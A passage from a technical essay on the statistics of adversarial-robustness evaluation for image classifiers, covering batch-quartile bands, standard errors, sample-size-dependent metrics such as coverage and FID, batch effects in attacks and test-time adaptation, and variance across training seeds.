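$$\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{IQR})\approx\frac{1.57\,s}{\sqrt{bK}}=\frac{1.57\,s}{\sqrt n}.$$

For a fixed number of images, the uncertainty in the interquartile range does not depend on batch size. With 2,100 images and a robust accuracy of 50%, it is about 1.7 points whether the evaluator uses 42 batches of 50 or 21 batches of 100. (The approximation is rough for seven batches of 300.) Larger batches narrow the range, so the same uncertainty is a larger share of it: 18% of 9.5 points with 42 batches, 25% of 6.7 points with 21, and 44% of 3.9 points with seven.

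Two evaluators who shuffle the same saved results with different seeds and split them into batches of 100 could therefore easily report different bands, one 5 points wide and the other 8. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the width would take about 136 batches, or 13,600 images.

For the eight invented batches, the estimated standard error depends on the quantile rule. Dividing the interquartile range of 5 points by $1.349\sqrt 8$ gives 1.3 points. The other two quantile rules in the earlier table, with ranges of 6 and 7 points, give 1.6 and 1.8. The random group formula gives 1.6, and the ordinary formula for a proportion, $\sqrt{0.48\times0.52/800}$, gives 1.8. All five numbers estimate the same standard error, and the last is by far the most reliable because it uses all 800 results directly.

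Among the methods that use only batch results, the standard deviation makes better use of the data than the quartiles do. With 21 batches it is uncertain by about 16% of its value, compared with 25% for the interquartile range. Even so, grouping loses information. The National Center for Health Statistics guide compares variance estimates from 1,200 normally distributed observations and from the same number in 60 groups of 20, and gives their relative errors as 4.1% and 18.3%. (It labels these figures relative variances, but they match the square roots.)

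A standard error estimated from the scatter of a few batches is itself noisy, and a confidence interval has to allow for that noise. For a 95% interval, Student's t distribution replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.09 for 21 batches and 2.45 for seven.

Shao and Tang describe another remedy, which comes from earlier work by Rao and Shao. The evaluator forms the random groups several times and averages the variance estimates. This makes the estimated standard error less erratic, but it does not make the score more precise. For an average over independent examples, the averaged variance estimate approaches $s^2/n$ as the number of repetitions grows, and the evaluator could have computed $s^2/n$ without any batches.

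### Rare successes disappear

Suppose an attack succeeds on 0.2% of examples. A batch of 100 then has no successes with probability $0.998^{100}$, or 82%. Since more than three quarters of batches typically have no successes, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile will usually all be zero. With 21 batches and NumPy's default rule, the upper quartile is the 16th smallest value, so it is zero whenever at least 16 batches have no successes, which happens 83% of the time.

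The graph would then show a flat line at zero with no band around it, as if the attack never worked. Yet 2,100 examples contain about four successes on average and have only a 1.5% chance of containing none, so the whole-set score would almost always show that the model can fail. For batches of 100, the upper quartile typically stays at zero until the true success rate passes 0.29%, and the median until it passes 0.69%. Strong attacks on weak models cause the same problem, because the quartiles also fail to show a robust accuracy of 0.2%.

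Survey statisticians had a similar problem. Deming describes a study of a telephone company's property in which some equipment was rare but costly. Only about one pole or manhole in 20 carried a loading coil, a device fitted to telephone lines, and often two or three of the ten subsamples contained none, a gap Tukey called a hole. The remedy is to leave out one subsample at a time and compute the result from the others, which works as long as the rare item appears in at least two subsamples. In the worked example, three of the ten subsamples had no loading coils, but the calculation still gave an average repair cost of about \$86 per coil or repeater (another device on the line) and a way to estimate its variance.

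The same approach works for rare attack successes. If four of the 21 batches contain one success each, leaving out one of those four gives a success rate of 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%, and leaving out any other batch gives 4 in 2,000, or 0.20%, so none of the 21 results is zero. Their spread, suitably scaled, gives a standard error of 0.09 percentage points for the whole-set rate of 0.19%. For a proportion and equal batches, the random group formula gives exactly the same standard error. The successes disappeared because the evaluator took quartiles of the batch results. The mean and standard deviation would have kept them. With only four successes, though, a symmetrical interval built from any standard error is crude, and an exact binomial interval is preferable.

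### What the band predicts

Without scaling, the band instead measures how much the metric will vary across new batches of the same size. The metric on a new batch of 100 independent images has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{100}$, however many images the evaluator has already tested. Testing more images would make the estimates of the quartiles more precise but would not bring the quartiles closer together.

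The spread across batches is the right measure for a detector that judges incoming images in batches, as Venkatesh and Steinbach proposed, because an operator needs to know how far a harmless batch can stray from the usual value. The rescaled interval would be too narrow for this purpose. With a batch standard deviation of 5 points and a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1, about two thirds of ordinary batches would fall outside the interval and set off an alarm.

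The quartiles are too close together to serve as alarm thresholds, but the sorted batch results contain better ones. If a new batch comes from the same source as the $K$ old ones and ties are negligible, it falls between the $i$-th and $j$-th sorted values with probability

$$\frac{j-i}{K+1}.$$

The results don't need to be normally distributed. With 21 batches, a new clean batch has a 10/22 (45%) chance of landing between the quartiles, at positions 6 and 16, and a 20/22 (91%) chance of landing between the lowest and highest results. An operator who treats anything outside that full range as suspicious will wrongly flag about one clean batch in eleven. Cutting false alarms to one in a hundred by this method would take 199 clean batches, far more than the 2,100 MNIST images can provide.

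For the boundary attack on MNIST this may not matter much. Clean density stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 across the batch sizes that Venkatesh and Steinbach tried, while the fully attacked images scored 0.22 or less. Cases are harder when the shift is about as large as the ordinary scatter between batches, which might happen when only a few images in a batch are adversarial.

### A fixed test set or similar images in general

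NIST's 2026 guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed test set, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on similar items in general. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that guidance, the usual standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

With a deterministic model and a fixed attack seed, the 50% score on the 2,100 images has no error as a measure of benchmark accuracy, yet a random split into batches of 100 still produces a band. Its width follows from the formula for drawing $b$ items from a fixed set of $n$ without putting them back:

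$$\mathrm{SD}_{\text{batch}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt b}\sqrt{\frac{n-b}{n-1}}.$$

The last factor is 0.98 here, which reduces the interquartile range from 6.7 points to about 6.6. Under benchmark accuracy, this range describes how random batches of 100 examples from this test set differ from each other, and it contains no information about error in the score. Dividing the range by $1.349\sqrt{21}$ gives an estimated standard error of about 1.1 points for the score as a measure of generalized accuracy.

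Statisticians had faced the same choice long before. McCarthy's guide for the National Center for Health Statistics distinguishes describing a finite population from drawing conclusions about an infinite "superpopulation" that might have produced it. The only formal difference is that the variance for the finite population is multiplied by $(N-n)/N$, where $N$ is the population size and $n$ is the sample size. When the sample is the entire population, this factor is zero. In Deming's inventory, the sample included about a third of the items in the class that contributed most of the variance, and allowing for this lowered the standard error by about 11%, to roughly \$40,000.

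When a model's answers are partly random, its benchmark accuracy is uncertain too. NIST splits the variance of the results into a part between questions, because some are harder than others, and a part within questions, because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. The split matters because tasks with similar average accuracy can differ in how much variance comes from each part. In NIST's data, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, the models' repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, and the differences between questions were larger.

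Batch quartiles from a single try per question would miss this contrast. Each result is 0 or 1 and averages 83%, so $s$ is about 0.38 and the interquartile range for batches of 100 is about 5 points on either task. Writing $\sigma_B^2$ for the variance between questions, $\sigma_W^2$ for the average variance within them and $r$ for the number of independent tries per question, the two standard errors are

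$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{generalized}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/r}{n}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2/r}{n}}.$$

More tries reduce the second towards zero, but the first can never fall below $\sigma_B/\sqrt n$. The same algebra applies to an attack that starts from an independent random point for each image, where the starting point takes the place of the random answer. An evaluator then has to attack each image several times to measure how much of the band comes from the images and how much from the starting points.

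NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, these gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. They require more assumptions about the data, although the method offers some ways to check them.

None of this settles which images count as similar. McCarthy uses an analogy from the statisticians Cornfield and Tukey, who compared inference to crossing a river with an island in the middle. Statistical methods cover the first span, from the observations to the island, which is the population the researcher actually sampled. Crossing from there to the far shore requires knowledge of the subject. A standard error of 1.1 points for MNIST digits covers only the first span, and only if the 2,100 images resemble a random draw from some larger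 collection of such digits. Judging whether the score also holds for handwriting from another country requires knowledge of the subject, and changing the batch size doesn't help.

### How the make-up of the batches changes the width

The formulas so far assume plain shuffling and unrelated examples. In the earlier balanced-class example, the batch standard deviation fell from 5 points to 4. With 2,100 images, that lowers the rescaled standard error from 1.1 points to 0.9.

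The smaller figure is correct if the class shares in the test set were fixed in advance. Shao and Tang give the rule from the survey literature that each group must reflect the original sampling design, so if a sample was drawn separately from several strata, every group should contain all of them. Batches from a test set with fixed class shares should therefore be balanced, and plain shuffling would overstate the standard error by a quarter in this example. If the class shares arose by chance, balancing hides a real source of uncertainty. A detector may need the unbalanced band in either case, because the class shares in the images it receives aren't fixed.

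Leaving the images in stored order can inflate the standard error. In the MNIST example with an easy half and a hard half, the unshuffled quartiles were about 20 points apart. Converting that range to a standard error over 100 batches gives 1.5 points, three times the correct value of 0.5. The formula is meant for interchangeable batches, but these come from two blocks with different accuracies.

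Related examples cause the opposite error. Suppose the 2,100 images are scans of 420 patients, five for each, and the results for two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. With $m$ related images per patient and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the whole-set score grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

which here is 2.2. The standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.6 points. Plain shuffling scatters each patient's images over different batches, so the band stays near 6.7 points and rescaling it still gives 1.1. If the evaluator instead keeps patients whole and puts 20 in each batch, the band widens to about 10 points, and rescaling gives the correct 1.6. Shao and Tang accordingly treat clusters as the units when forming random groups, and advise using the method only when there are many clusters.

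Between 1959 and 1962, the National Center for Health Statistics examined 6,672 adults selected in geographic clusters. People who live near each other tend to be alike in income, diet and medical care. For 30 subgroups, McCarthy compared the variance of the estimated share with high blood pressure when accounting for the survey design with the variance when treating each person as an independent draw. The ratio of the first variance to the second ranged from 0.45 to 2.87 and averaged 1.31. Some ratios fall below 1 partly by chance and partly because the survey also used stratification, which tends to make estimates more precise.

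For a detector in a hospital, the right band depends on how the scans arrive and are batched. If each patient's five scans come in together, the 10-point band describes the variation the operator will see. If the system mixes scans from many patients before forming batches, the 6.7-point band is closer to that variation.

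## Metrics, attacks and models whose results depend on the batch

The width calculations assume that each test image has its own result, which does not depend on how the images are batched. This is nearly true for robust accuracy under an ordinary attack on an ordinary classifier. It is false for metrics that change with the number of images, attacks that weaken when the software processes many images together, and models whose output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. In these cases, changing the batch size can change the score as well as its spread.

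### Metrics that change with sample size

Coverage, the share of training-image spheres that contain at least one query image, is the clearest example. An extra query image can land in a sphere that was empty, but it cannot empty one that was already hit, so coverage never falls as images are added. If each query image lands in a given sphere with probability $p$, independently of the others, a batch of $b$ images hits that sphere with probability

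$$1-(1-p)^b.$$

With $p=0.0005$, a batch of 100 images would hit 4.9% of such spheres on average, and 2,100 images would hit 65%, a difference due only to the number of images.

Density, an average over query images, has no such drift. The last two columns of this table apply the formulas from Naeem and colleagues to the MNIST split in the 2022 study, with 67,900 training images:

| Query images | Share of spheres hit if $p=0.0005$ | Expected clean coverage, MNIST | Expected clean density |
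|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.7% | 1 |
| 500 | 22% | 3.6% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 7.0% | 1 |
| 2,100 | 65% | 14% | 1 |

The MNIST values are lower because the spheres are smaller. The average probability that a clean image is in a given sphere is 5/67,900, or about 0.00007.

Venkatesh and Steinbach saw the same contrast when they varied the batch size in their boundary attack experiments. On all three datasets, coverage rose gradually with the number of images until it reached the whole-set value. Clean density hardly changed, staying between 0.96 and 1.05 on OrganMNIST, for example. They list the sensitivity of coverage to sample size among the method's shortcomings.

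Whole-set coverage can never be lower than the highest batch result, because the whole set contains every batch, and it will normally lie above the entire band between the batch quartiles. Rescaling the band does not help. For the MNIST split, the subsampling procedure would subtract the whole-set value of 14% from the batch value of 0.7%, multiply the difference by $\sqrt{100/2100}$, and subtract the result from 14%. Because the difference is negative, this would put the interval near 17%, further from the batch results than the whole-set value is. There is also no fixed true value for an interval to contain, because clean coverage approaches 100% as the number of query images grows.

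A detection threshold chosen from the coverage of a large set of images could fail on small batches. Under the boundary attack, all 2,100 altered MNIST images together had a coverage of 0.4%, against 14% for the clean ones. An alarm set about halfway between, at 7%, would go off for essentially every clean batch of 100, because the expected coverage of such a batch is only 0.7%.

If an evaluator wants the typical coverage of a batch of 100 without relying on one particular split, the saved results are enough. Suppose $h_i$ of the $n$ query images lie in sphere $i$. The average coverage over all possible batches of size $b$ is

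$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\binom{n-h_i}{b}\Big/\binom{n}{b}\right],$$

where the fraction in brackets is the chance that a random batch misses the sphere altogether. This gives the centre of the batch results but not their spread.

Worst-class robust accuracy, which some evaluators report, has the same problem as geometric metrics. Suppose a model withstands an attack on exactly half the images in each of ten classes. A balanced batch of 100 has ten images per class, and the lowest class accuracy will average about 26% by chance alone. On 2,100 images it will average about 45%. Quartiles of batch results would therefore make the model's weakest class look much weaker than it is.

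A quick way to check whether a metric is a plain average is to compare the whole-set score with the mean score of equal-sized batches. The two agree exactly for robust accuracy, density, and attack success rate when every batch has the same number of attempts. If they differ by more than rounding error, the metric is not a plain average, and the batch scores may not be centred on the whole-set score.

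### Precedents from image generation

Researchers who evaluate image generators met this problem earlier. The Inception Score uses a classifier called Inception, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, to rate generated images. If $p(y|x)$ is the classifier's probability distribution over classes for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of those distributions over all the images, the score is

$$\exp\Big(\text{average over } x \text{ of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

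where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

The original proposal recommended computing the Inception Score on ten sets of 5,000 images and reporting the mean and standard deviation, which is close to using reporting batches. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, objected that 5,000 images are too few to estimate $p(y)$ over 1,000 classes. They also showed that the score depends on the number of splits, which is an arbitrary setting. Scoring 50,000 images as one set gave 9.915, while splitting the same images into 20 sets gave a slightly lower mean of 9.814.

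They propose estimating $p(y)$ once from the whole set and dropping the exponential. The score is then an average over images, so any division into equal batches gives the same mean. This fix cannot work for coverage, because whether an image hits a new sphere depends on which other images are present.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares generated images with real ones. The Inception network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$ of the features for each set of images, and then

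$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

If two sets of images come from the same source, their true FID is zero, and because FID cannot be negative, any sampling error pushes the estimate up. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should be almost indistinguishable, in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. With 10,000 images from each set, the FID was still about 8.1 and falling as the sample size increased. The standard deviation across repeated estimates was below 0.5, so an interval based on it would have been narrow and far from zero. They warn that such low variance can mislead people into thinking they have the true value.

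Using the same number of images for every model does not fully solve the problem of bias in FID. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias is roughly $a/n$ for $n$ generated images, where $a$ depends on the generator. They trained two generators with identical architectures and found that their FID ranking depended on $n$. Bińkowski and colleagues had already built an artificial example in which FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

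Because the bias shrinks predictably as the sample grows, an evaluator can estimate it and remove it. Suppose the true FID is 5 and the bias with $n$ images is $30{,}000/n$. On average, a set of 10,000 images gives 8, and a separate set of 20,000 gives 6.5. Doubling the second result and subtracting the first gives $2\times6.5-8=5$, and the same calculation removes any bias proportional to $1/n$. The subtraction also magnifies random error, so the method needs precise estimates. Chong and Forsyth used a more elaborate version, fitting a straight line to 15 FID values at different sample sizes and extrapolating to infinitely many images.

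Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that when the features are exactly normally distributed, the worst-case bias with $d$ features and $n$ images grows as $d^2/n$, while the random error grows only as about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Ordinary FID therefore needs a number of images proportional to $d^2$, but they built an estimator that needs only a number proportional to $d$. They also extended the extrapolation method to remove further terms of the bias. One version was about as accurate with 10,000 ImageNet-style images as the 2019 method was with 50,000.

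Bińkowski and colleagues proposed a different metric, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It measures the similarity of two images' features with the function $(x\cdot y/d+1)^3$. KID adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. Leaving out the comparison of each image with itself makes the estimate unbiased at every sample size. In their experiments they averaged KID over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images, which is valid because each subset estimates the same quantity. The mean of the subset results is therefore unbiased, but their median can still be biased if the results are skewed.

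An unbiased metric can still miss a difference when the batch is small. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, took two samples of 780 real items, altered the features of one sample in a known way, and tested whether KID's standard kernel could distinguish them. It detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 runs. It detected a rotation of the features in at most 3 of 20, although the rotation moved the distribution at least as far, because the rotation left the mean and total variance unchanged. On image features, it detected the rotation in only 2 of 5 runs with 20,000 images in each sample. They recommend reporting the sample size together with the kinds of change the metric can detect at that size. The same advice would suit a detector of adversarial batches, since an attack does not have to shift any mean.

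A detector needs to compare batches of equal size. A clean batch of 100 then has the same bias as the clean batches used to set the threshold, so the bias is harmless. Equal sizes help less when an evaluator wants to say which of two attacks changes a metric more, because the bias may differ between the attacks. In both cases, evaluators should report the whole-set value beside the quartiles, with the number of images used for each. If the whole-set value and the quartiles disagree, readers can see that sample size matters.

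### Attacks that weaken in large batches

Reporting batches are used only to compute statistics, and the evaluator can form them after the attack has finished. An attack batch is the group of images that the hardware processes together while the attack runs, and its size usually depends on GPU memory. The two are easy to confuse because a program that loads 100 images, attacks them and prints their accuracy uses the same group for both purposes. Changing the batch size in that program changes the reporting and may also change the attack.

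In principle the attack batch should not matter. Suppose it holds $A$ images and the software averages their losses, $L=\frac1A\sum_j L_j$. Only image $i$'s own loss depends on image $i$, so

$$\nabla_{x_i}L=\frac1A\nabla_{x_i}L_i.$$

The gradient points the same way as it would if the image were alone, but it is $A$ times shorter. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each component, so the length is irrelevant. The version for perturbations limited in Euclidean length (the $L_2$ norm, as opposed to the largest change to any pixel value, the $L_\infty$ norm) divides the gradient by its own length:

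$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}.$$

The factor $1/A$ cancels.

In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum (2023) nevertheless found that larger attack batches produced weaker attacks. They attacked the networks InceptionV3, Xception, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 using ImageNetV2, which contains 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class. They ran the single-step gradient method and a 32-step version of projected gradient descent, each under both norms, with attack batch sizes doubling from 1 to 128. They repeated every run five times and averaged the results.

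The attack success rate fell as batch size increased for every network and attack. The largest drop was for projected gradient descent in the $L_2$ norm against InceptionV3, from 94.54% with images attacked one at a time to 85.47% in batches of 128. This drop of nine percentage points is much larger than the standard error, which is 0.3 percentage points for a success rate near 90% on 10,000 images. The drops were larger for $L_2$ attacks than for $L_\infty$ attacks, and larger for InceptionV3 and Xception than for the other two networks.

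Redgrave and Crum attribute the weaker attacks to averaging the loss over the batch. As the batch grows, each image's gradient shrinks, until some gradients are too small for the computer to handle properly. They tested this by adding the losses instead of averaging them, which removes the factor $1/A$ and takes no extra computing time. The attacks then kept their strength at every batch size.

They also repeated the experiments with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which weakened the attacks at all batch sizes. But in large batches, 16-bit attacks with summed losses often did better than 32-bit attacks with averaged losses.

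#### Why dividing by the length does not help

The experiments are good evidence that averaging causes the drop. However, Redgrave and Crum do not explain why the averaging factor still has an effect when their formula divides each gradient by its length, which should cancel it.

Rounding is an unlikely explanation. All their batch sizes are powers of two, and dividing a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so it loses no digits unless the result is too small to represent. This happens easily in 16-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $6\times10^{-8}$. A gradient component of $10^{-6}$ divided by 128 becomes zero, and the attack doesn't change that pixel. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is below $10^{-37}$, and few gradients should be that small.

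The code may instead have divided by the length of the whole batch's gradient rather than each image's own. Each image would then get only a share of the budget, and a smaller share in larger batches. But adding the losses would not have fixed that, because dividing by the whole batch's gradient length also cancels the factor $1/A$.

A more plausible cause is a safeguard in the software. Programs often set a minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, attack code from a French research institute, divides an $L_2$ gradient by its length or by $10^{-6}$, whichever is larger. TensorFlow's *tf.compat.v2.linalg.l2_normalize*, a general function in the software library whose pretrained networks Redgrave and Crum used, sets a similar minimum.

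Suppose a network classifies an image confidently, with the raw score of the correct class 12 above the next highest. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then scaled by about $e^{-12}$, or $6\times10^{-6}$. If the rest of the gradient has a length of about 1, the gradient for an image attacked alone is above the floor, and the image gets the full step. When the loss is averaged over a batch, the image gets 77% of the step in a batch of 8, 19% in a batch of 32, and less than 5% in a batch of 128.

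This would explain why summing works and why $L_2$ attacks were affected most, but not the smaller drops for 32-bit $L_\infty$ attacks, which do not divide by length. Redgrave and Crum do not say whether their code had a floor, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or correction, but later work supports part of the account. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show that underflow and rounding make cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness, and that the error depends on the gap between the two highest raw scores. They divide all the scores by that gap, times a suitable constant, before computing the loss, which produced stronger attacks than four other loss functions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their analysis covers single images, so it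 confirms that tiny gradients weaken attacks but does not show that batch size is the cause.

The nine-point figure may therefore be specific to one implementation, but guarding against batch dependence is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. An evaluator can sum the losses, then attack a few hundred images both one at a time and in the usual batches. If the results differ by more than they do between repeated runs, something in the code depends on the batch.

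Redgrave and Crum consider the switch harder to make in adversarial training, where developers train a model on attacked images, because the size of the loss also affects the weight updates. But if the program computes the attack and the weight update separately, a developer could sum the losses for the attack and average them for the weight update.

#### Attacks that share one perturbation

Some attacks depend on the batch by design. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes an attack that searches for one perturbation that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label to each image in a batch. The paper reports that, after 200 steps on images of 224 by 224 pixels, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of about 160 or fewer. In larger batches it succeeded on more images but a smaller share of the batch, probably because the search concentrated on the easier images.

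When an attack uses one perturbation for a whole batch, the batch is part of the task, and a success rate means little without the batch size. Because the images share a perturbation, their outcomes are partly correlated, so ten batches of 100 images are closer to ten independent observations than to a thousand.

For any attack, the caption should give the attack batch size and the reporting batch size separately, for example: "We ran the attack on batches of 64, summing the losses in each batch. We report results over batches of 100, formed after the attack."

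### Models whose answers depend on other inputs

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. For a value $z$ in one channel of such a layer, the output is

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the current batch. Afterwards an ordinary network uses fixed values stored from training, so each image gets the same answer whatever comes with it.

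The outputs of some models still depend on the current batch at test time. This is one form of test-time adaptation, which helps a model handle conditions absent from its training data, such as different weather or lighting. An ordinary network can also depend on the batch by accident if the evaluator forgets to switch it out of training mode.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can move a batch mean by any amount with a single malicious value. If 199 of 200 values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the attacker sets the last one to 100, the batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 7.1. A harmless image's value of 1 then normalises to 0.07 instead of about 1. Real shifts are smaller, because the attacker can change only the input pixels and each image contributes many values to a channel, but the attacker can control several images at once.

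Several adaptation methods are designed to filter out suspicious inputs. In one experiment by Park and colleagues, 40 of the 200 images in each batch were malicious. After filtering, malicious images still made up at least 15% of the remaining images, because the filters target low-confidence inputs and the network was confident about the malicious ones.

Park and colleagues propose replacing the batch mean with the median. An attacker who controls less than half the values can move the median only by a limited amount. The change improved robustness in every case they tried, across three benchmarks, seven adaptation methods and four attack scenarios. The protection is incomplete because their method still averages the squared distances from the median, so in the example with 200 values the standard deviation would stay at 7.1. They also tested a median for the spread, which defended strongly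 against attacks but made the model substantially less accurate.

Dependence on the batch can also help the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Goldwasser and colleagues that defending against arbitrary adversarial examples at test time requires larger batches. The proof uses a slightly different definition of a defence. Evaluators will therefore continue to encounter models whose results depend on the batch.

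#### What happens to the statistics

The usual definition of an adversarial example treats the model's output as a function of one input, $f(x')$. If a model adapts to its inference batch, the group of inputs it receives together, its output for one input also depends on the others in the batch. An attacker can therefore change an image's predicted label without touching that image, by altering other images in the batch. An evaluator has to say whether such errors count as successful attacks, and whether the perturbation budget limits the change to each image or the number of images the attacker controls.

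The results within an inference batch are also no longer independent. If one batch shifts $\mu$ in an unhelpful direction, the results for all its images get worse. Suppose a model withstands an attack on half of 10,000 images, processed in inference batches of 200, and results within a batch have a correlation of only 0.02. The variance of the whole-set score grows by a factor of $1+199\times0.02$, or almost 5, so the standard error rises from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

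Shuffling the saved results hides the correlation, as it does with several scans of one patient. Shuffled groups of 200 have an interquartile range of about 4.8 points, and rescaling it gives a standard error of 0.5 points, which is too small. If the evaluator uses the 50 inference batches as reporting batches, the range is about 10.6 points, and rescaling gives the correct standard error of 1.1 points.

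Some attacks yield even fewer independent results. In the targeted attack that Park and colleagues describe, the attacker alters part of a batch so that the model assigns a chosen label to one chosen image. Each batch yields one success or failure, so 10,000 images in batches of 200 provide 50 results, and the standard error of the success rate can be as high as 7 percentage points.

Batches also stop being independent when a model's adaptation carries over from one batch to the next. If a model keeps updating its parameters, malicious images in the third batch may still harm its performance in the fortieth. Park and colleagues' tests include such cumulative attacks. In this setting, only complete sequences of batches are independent, provided each starts from a fresh copy of the model. Fifty batches from one sequence therefore count as one independent result, even if their quartiles are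 close together.

To check whether a model's predictions depend on the batch, an evaluator can run it twice on the same unaltered images, shuffled differently each time. An ordinary deterministic classifier will give every image the same label both times, apart from a few borderline cases caused by rounding. If many labels change, the evaluator should keep each inference batch whole when forming reporting batches, and should save the labels the model gave during the attack instead of running it again on regrouped images. Clean and attacked images also need inference batches of the same size, because a mean over 20 images is noisier than one over 200 and can lower accuracy even without an attack.

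## Randomness that affects a whole run at once

An adaptive model makes the results for images in one inference batch depend on each other, while a training seed affects the results for the entire test set. Regrouping the images cannot reveal the seed's effect, because every group contains the same shift.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier twice, changing only the random seed, and one network withstands an attack on 46% of images in general and the other on 54%. An evaluator tests each network on 2,100 images in random batches of 100. The quantile bands over batches are both about 6.7 points wide, centred near 46% and 54%. Someone who sees only one band, or the 1.1-point standard error of that network's score, cannot tell that retraining moves the score by 8 points.

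Whether the band includes a source of randomness depends on how often the program samples it. Projected gradient descent draws a new starting point for every image, so some batches get better starting points than others, which widens the band. An attack that computes one perturbation for all images draws its starting point once per run, so a poor draw weakens the attack on every batch, and the band doesn't show how much results would vary between runs.

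Fixed settings, such as the number of attack steps, also shift the scores of all batches together, though they aren't random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends handling them differently from random variation. Averaging over repeated draws reduces the random variation. For fixed settings, evaluators should try other reasonable choices and report how much the score changes.

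### Why more test images do not help

Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of true robust accuracy across training seeds, and $s$ the standard deviation of the results for single images, as before. If an evaluator averages the scores of $J$ networks trained with different seeds, each tested on $n$ images, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{J}.$$

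The number of images appears only in the first term. With a robust accuracy of 50% and an invented seed standard deviation of 3 points, the standard errors are:

| Images $n$ | Seeds $J$ | From images (points) | From seeds (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,100 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

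Rescaling the batch quartiles from a single run estimates only the third column. With a million images, this method would give a standard error of 0.05 points, which is sixty times too small for a claim about the training method.

An uncertainty interval without a seed term would be correct for a claim about one released network, because that network's seed is fixed. RobustBench ranks released networks, so its entries don't need a seed term unless a reader takes the ranking as evidence that one training method is better than another.

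### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the size of the seed term for certified robustness, the share of inputs on which a program called a verifier proves that no attack within the budget can succeed. They used α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2025. The verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted inputs, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose.

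Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the networks had the same architecture and training settings but different seeds. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars. They then ran the verifier on the first 100 test inputs for every network, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

At a budget of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the MNIST inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds. The ordinary accuracy of the same ten networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On the Mars images, the largest standard deviation in certified robustness was 11.8 points, compared with 0.198 points for accuracy.

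Almost all of the 28.9-point spread on MNIST comes from differences between the networks, not from sampling 100 inputs. A 54.3% share measured on 100 independent inputs has a standard error of 5.0 points, and removing that variance reduces the spread only to 28.5 points.

The stopping rule held accuracy nearly constant, which makes the contrast with robustness less remarkable. The rule may also have let some networks train for longer than others, which could affect robustness. Robustness is also sensitive to the budget. Average certified robustness falls from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. Networks that differed by 0.001, or a seventh, in the budget at which proofs start to fail would therefore produce roughly the observed standard deviation of 28.9 points.

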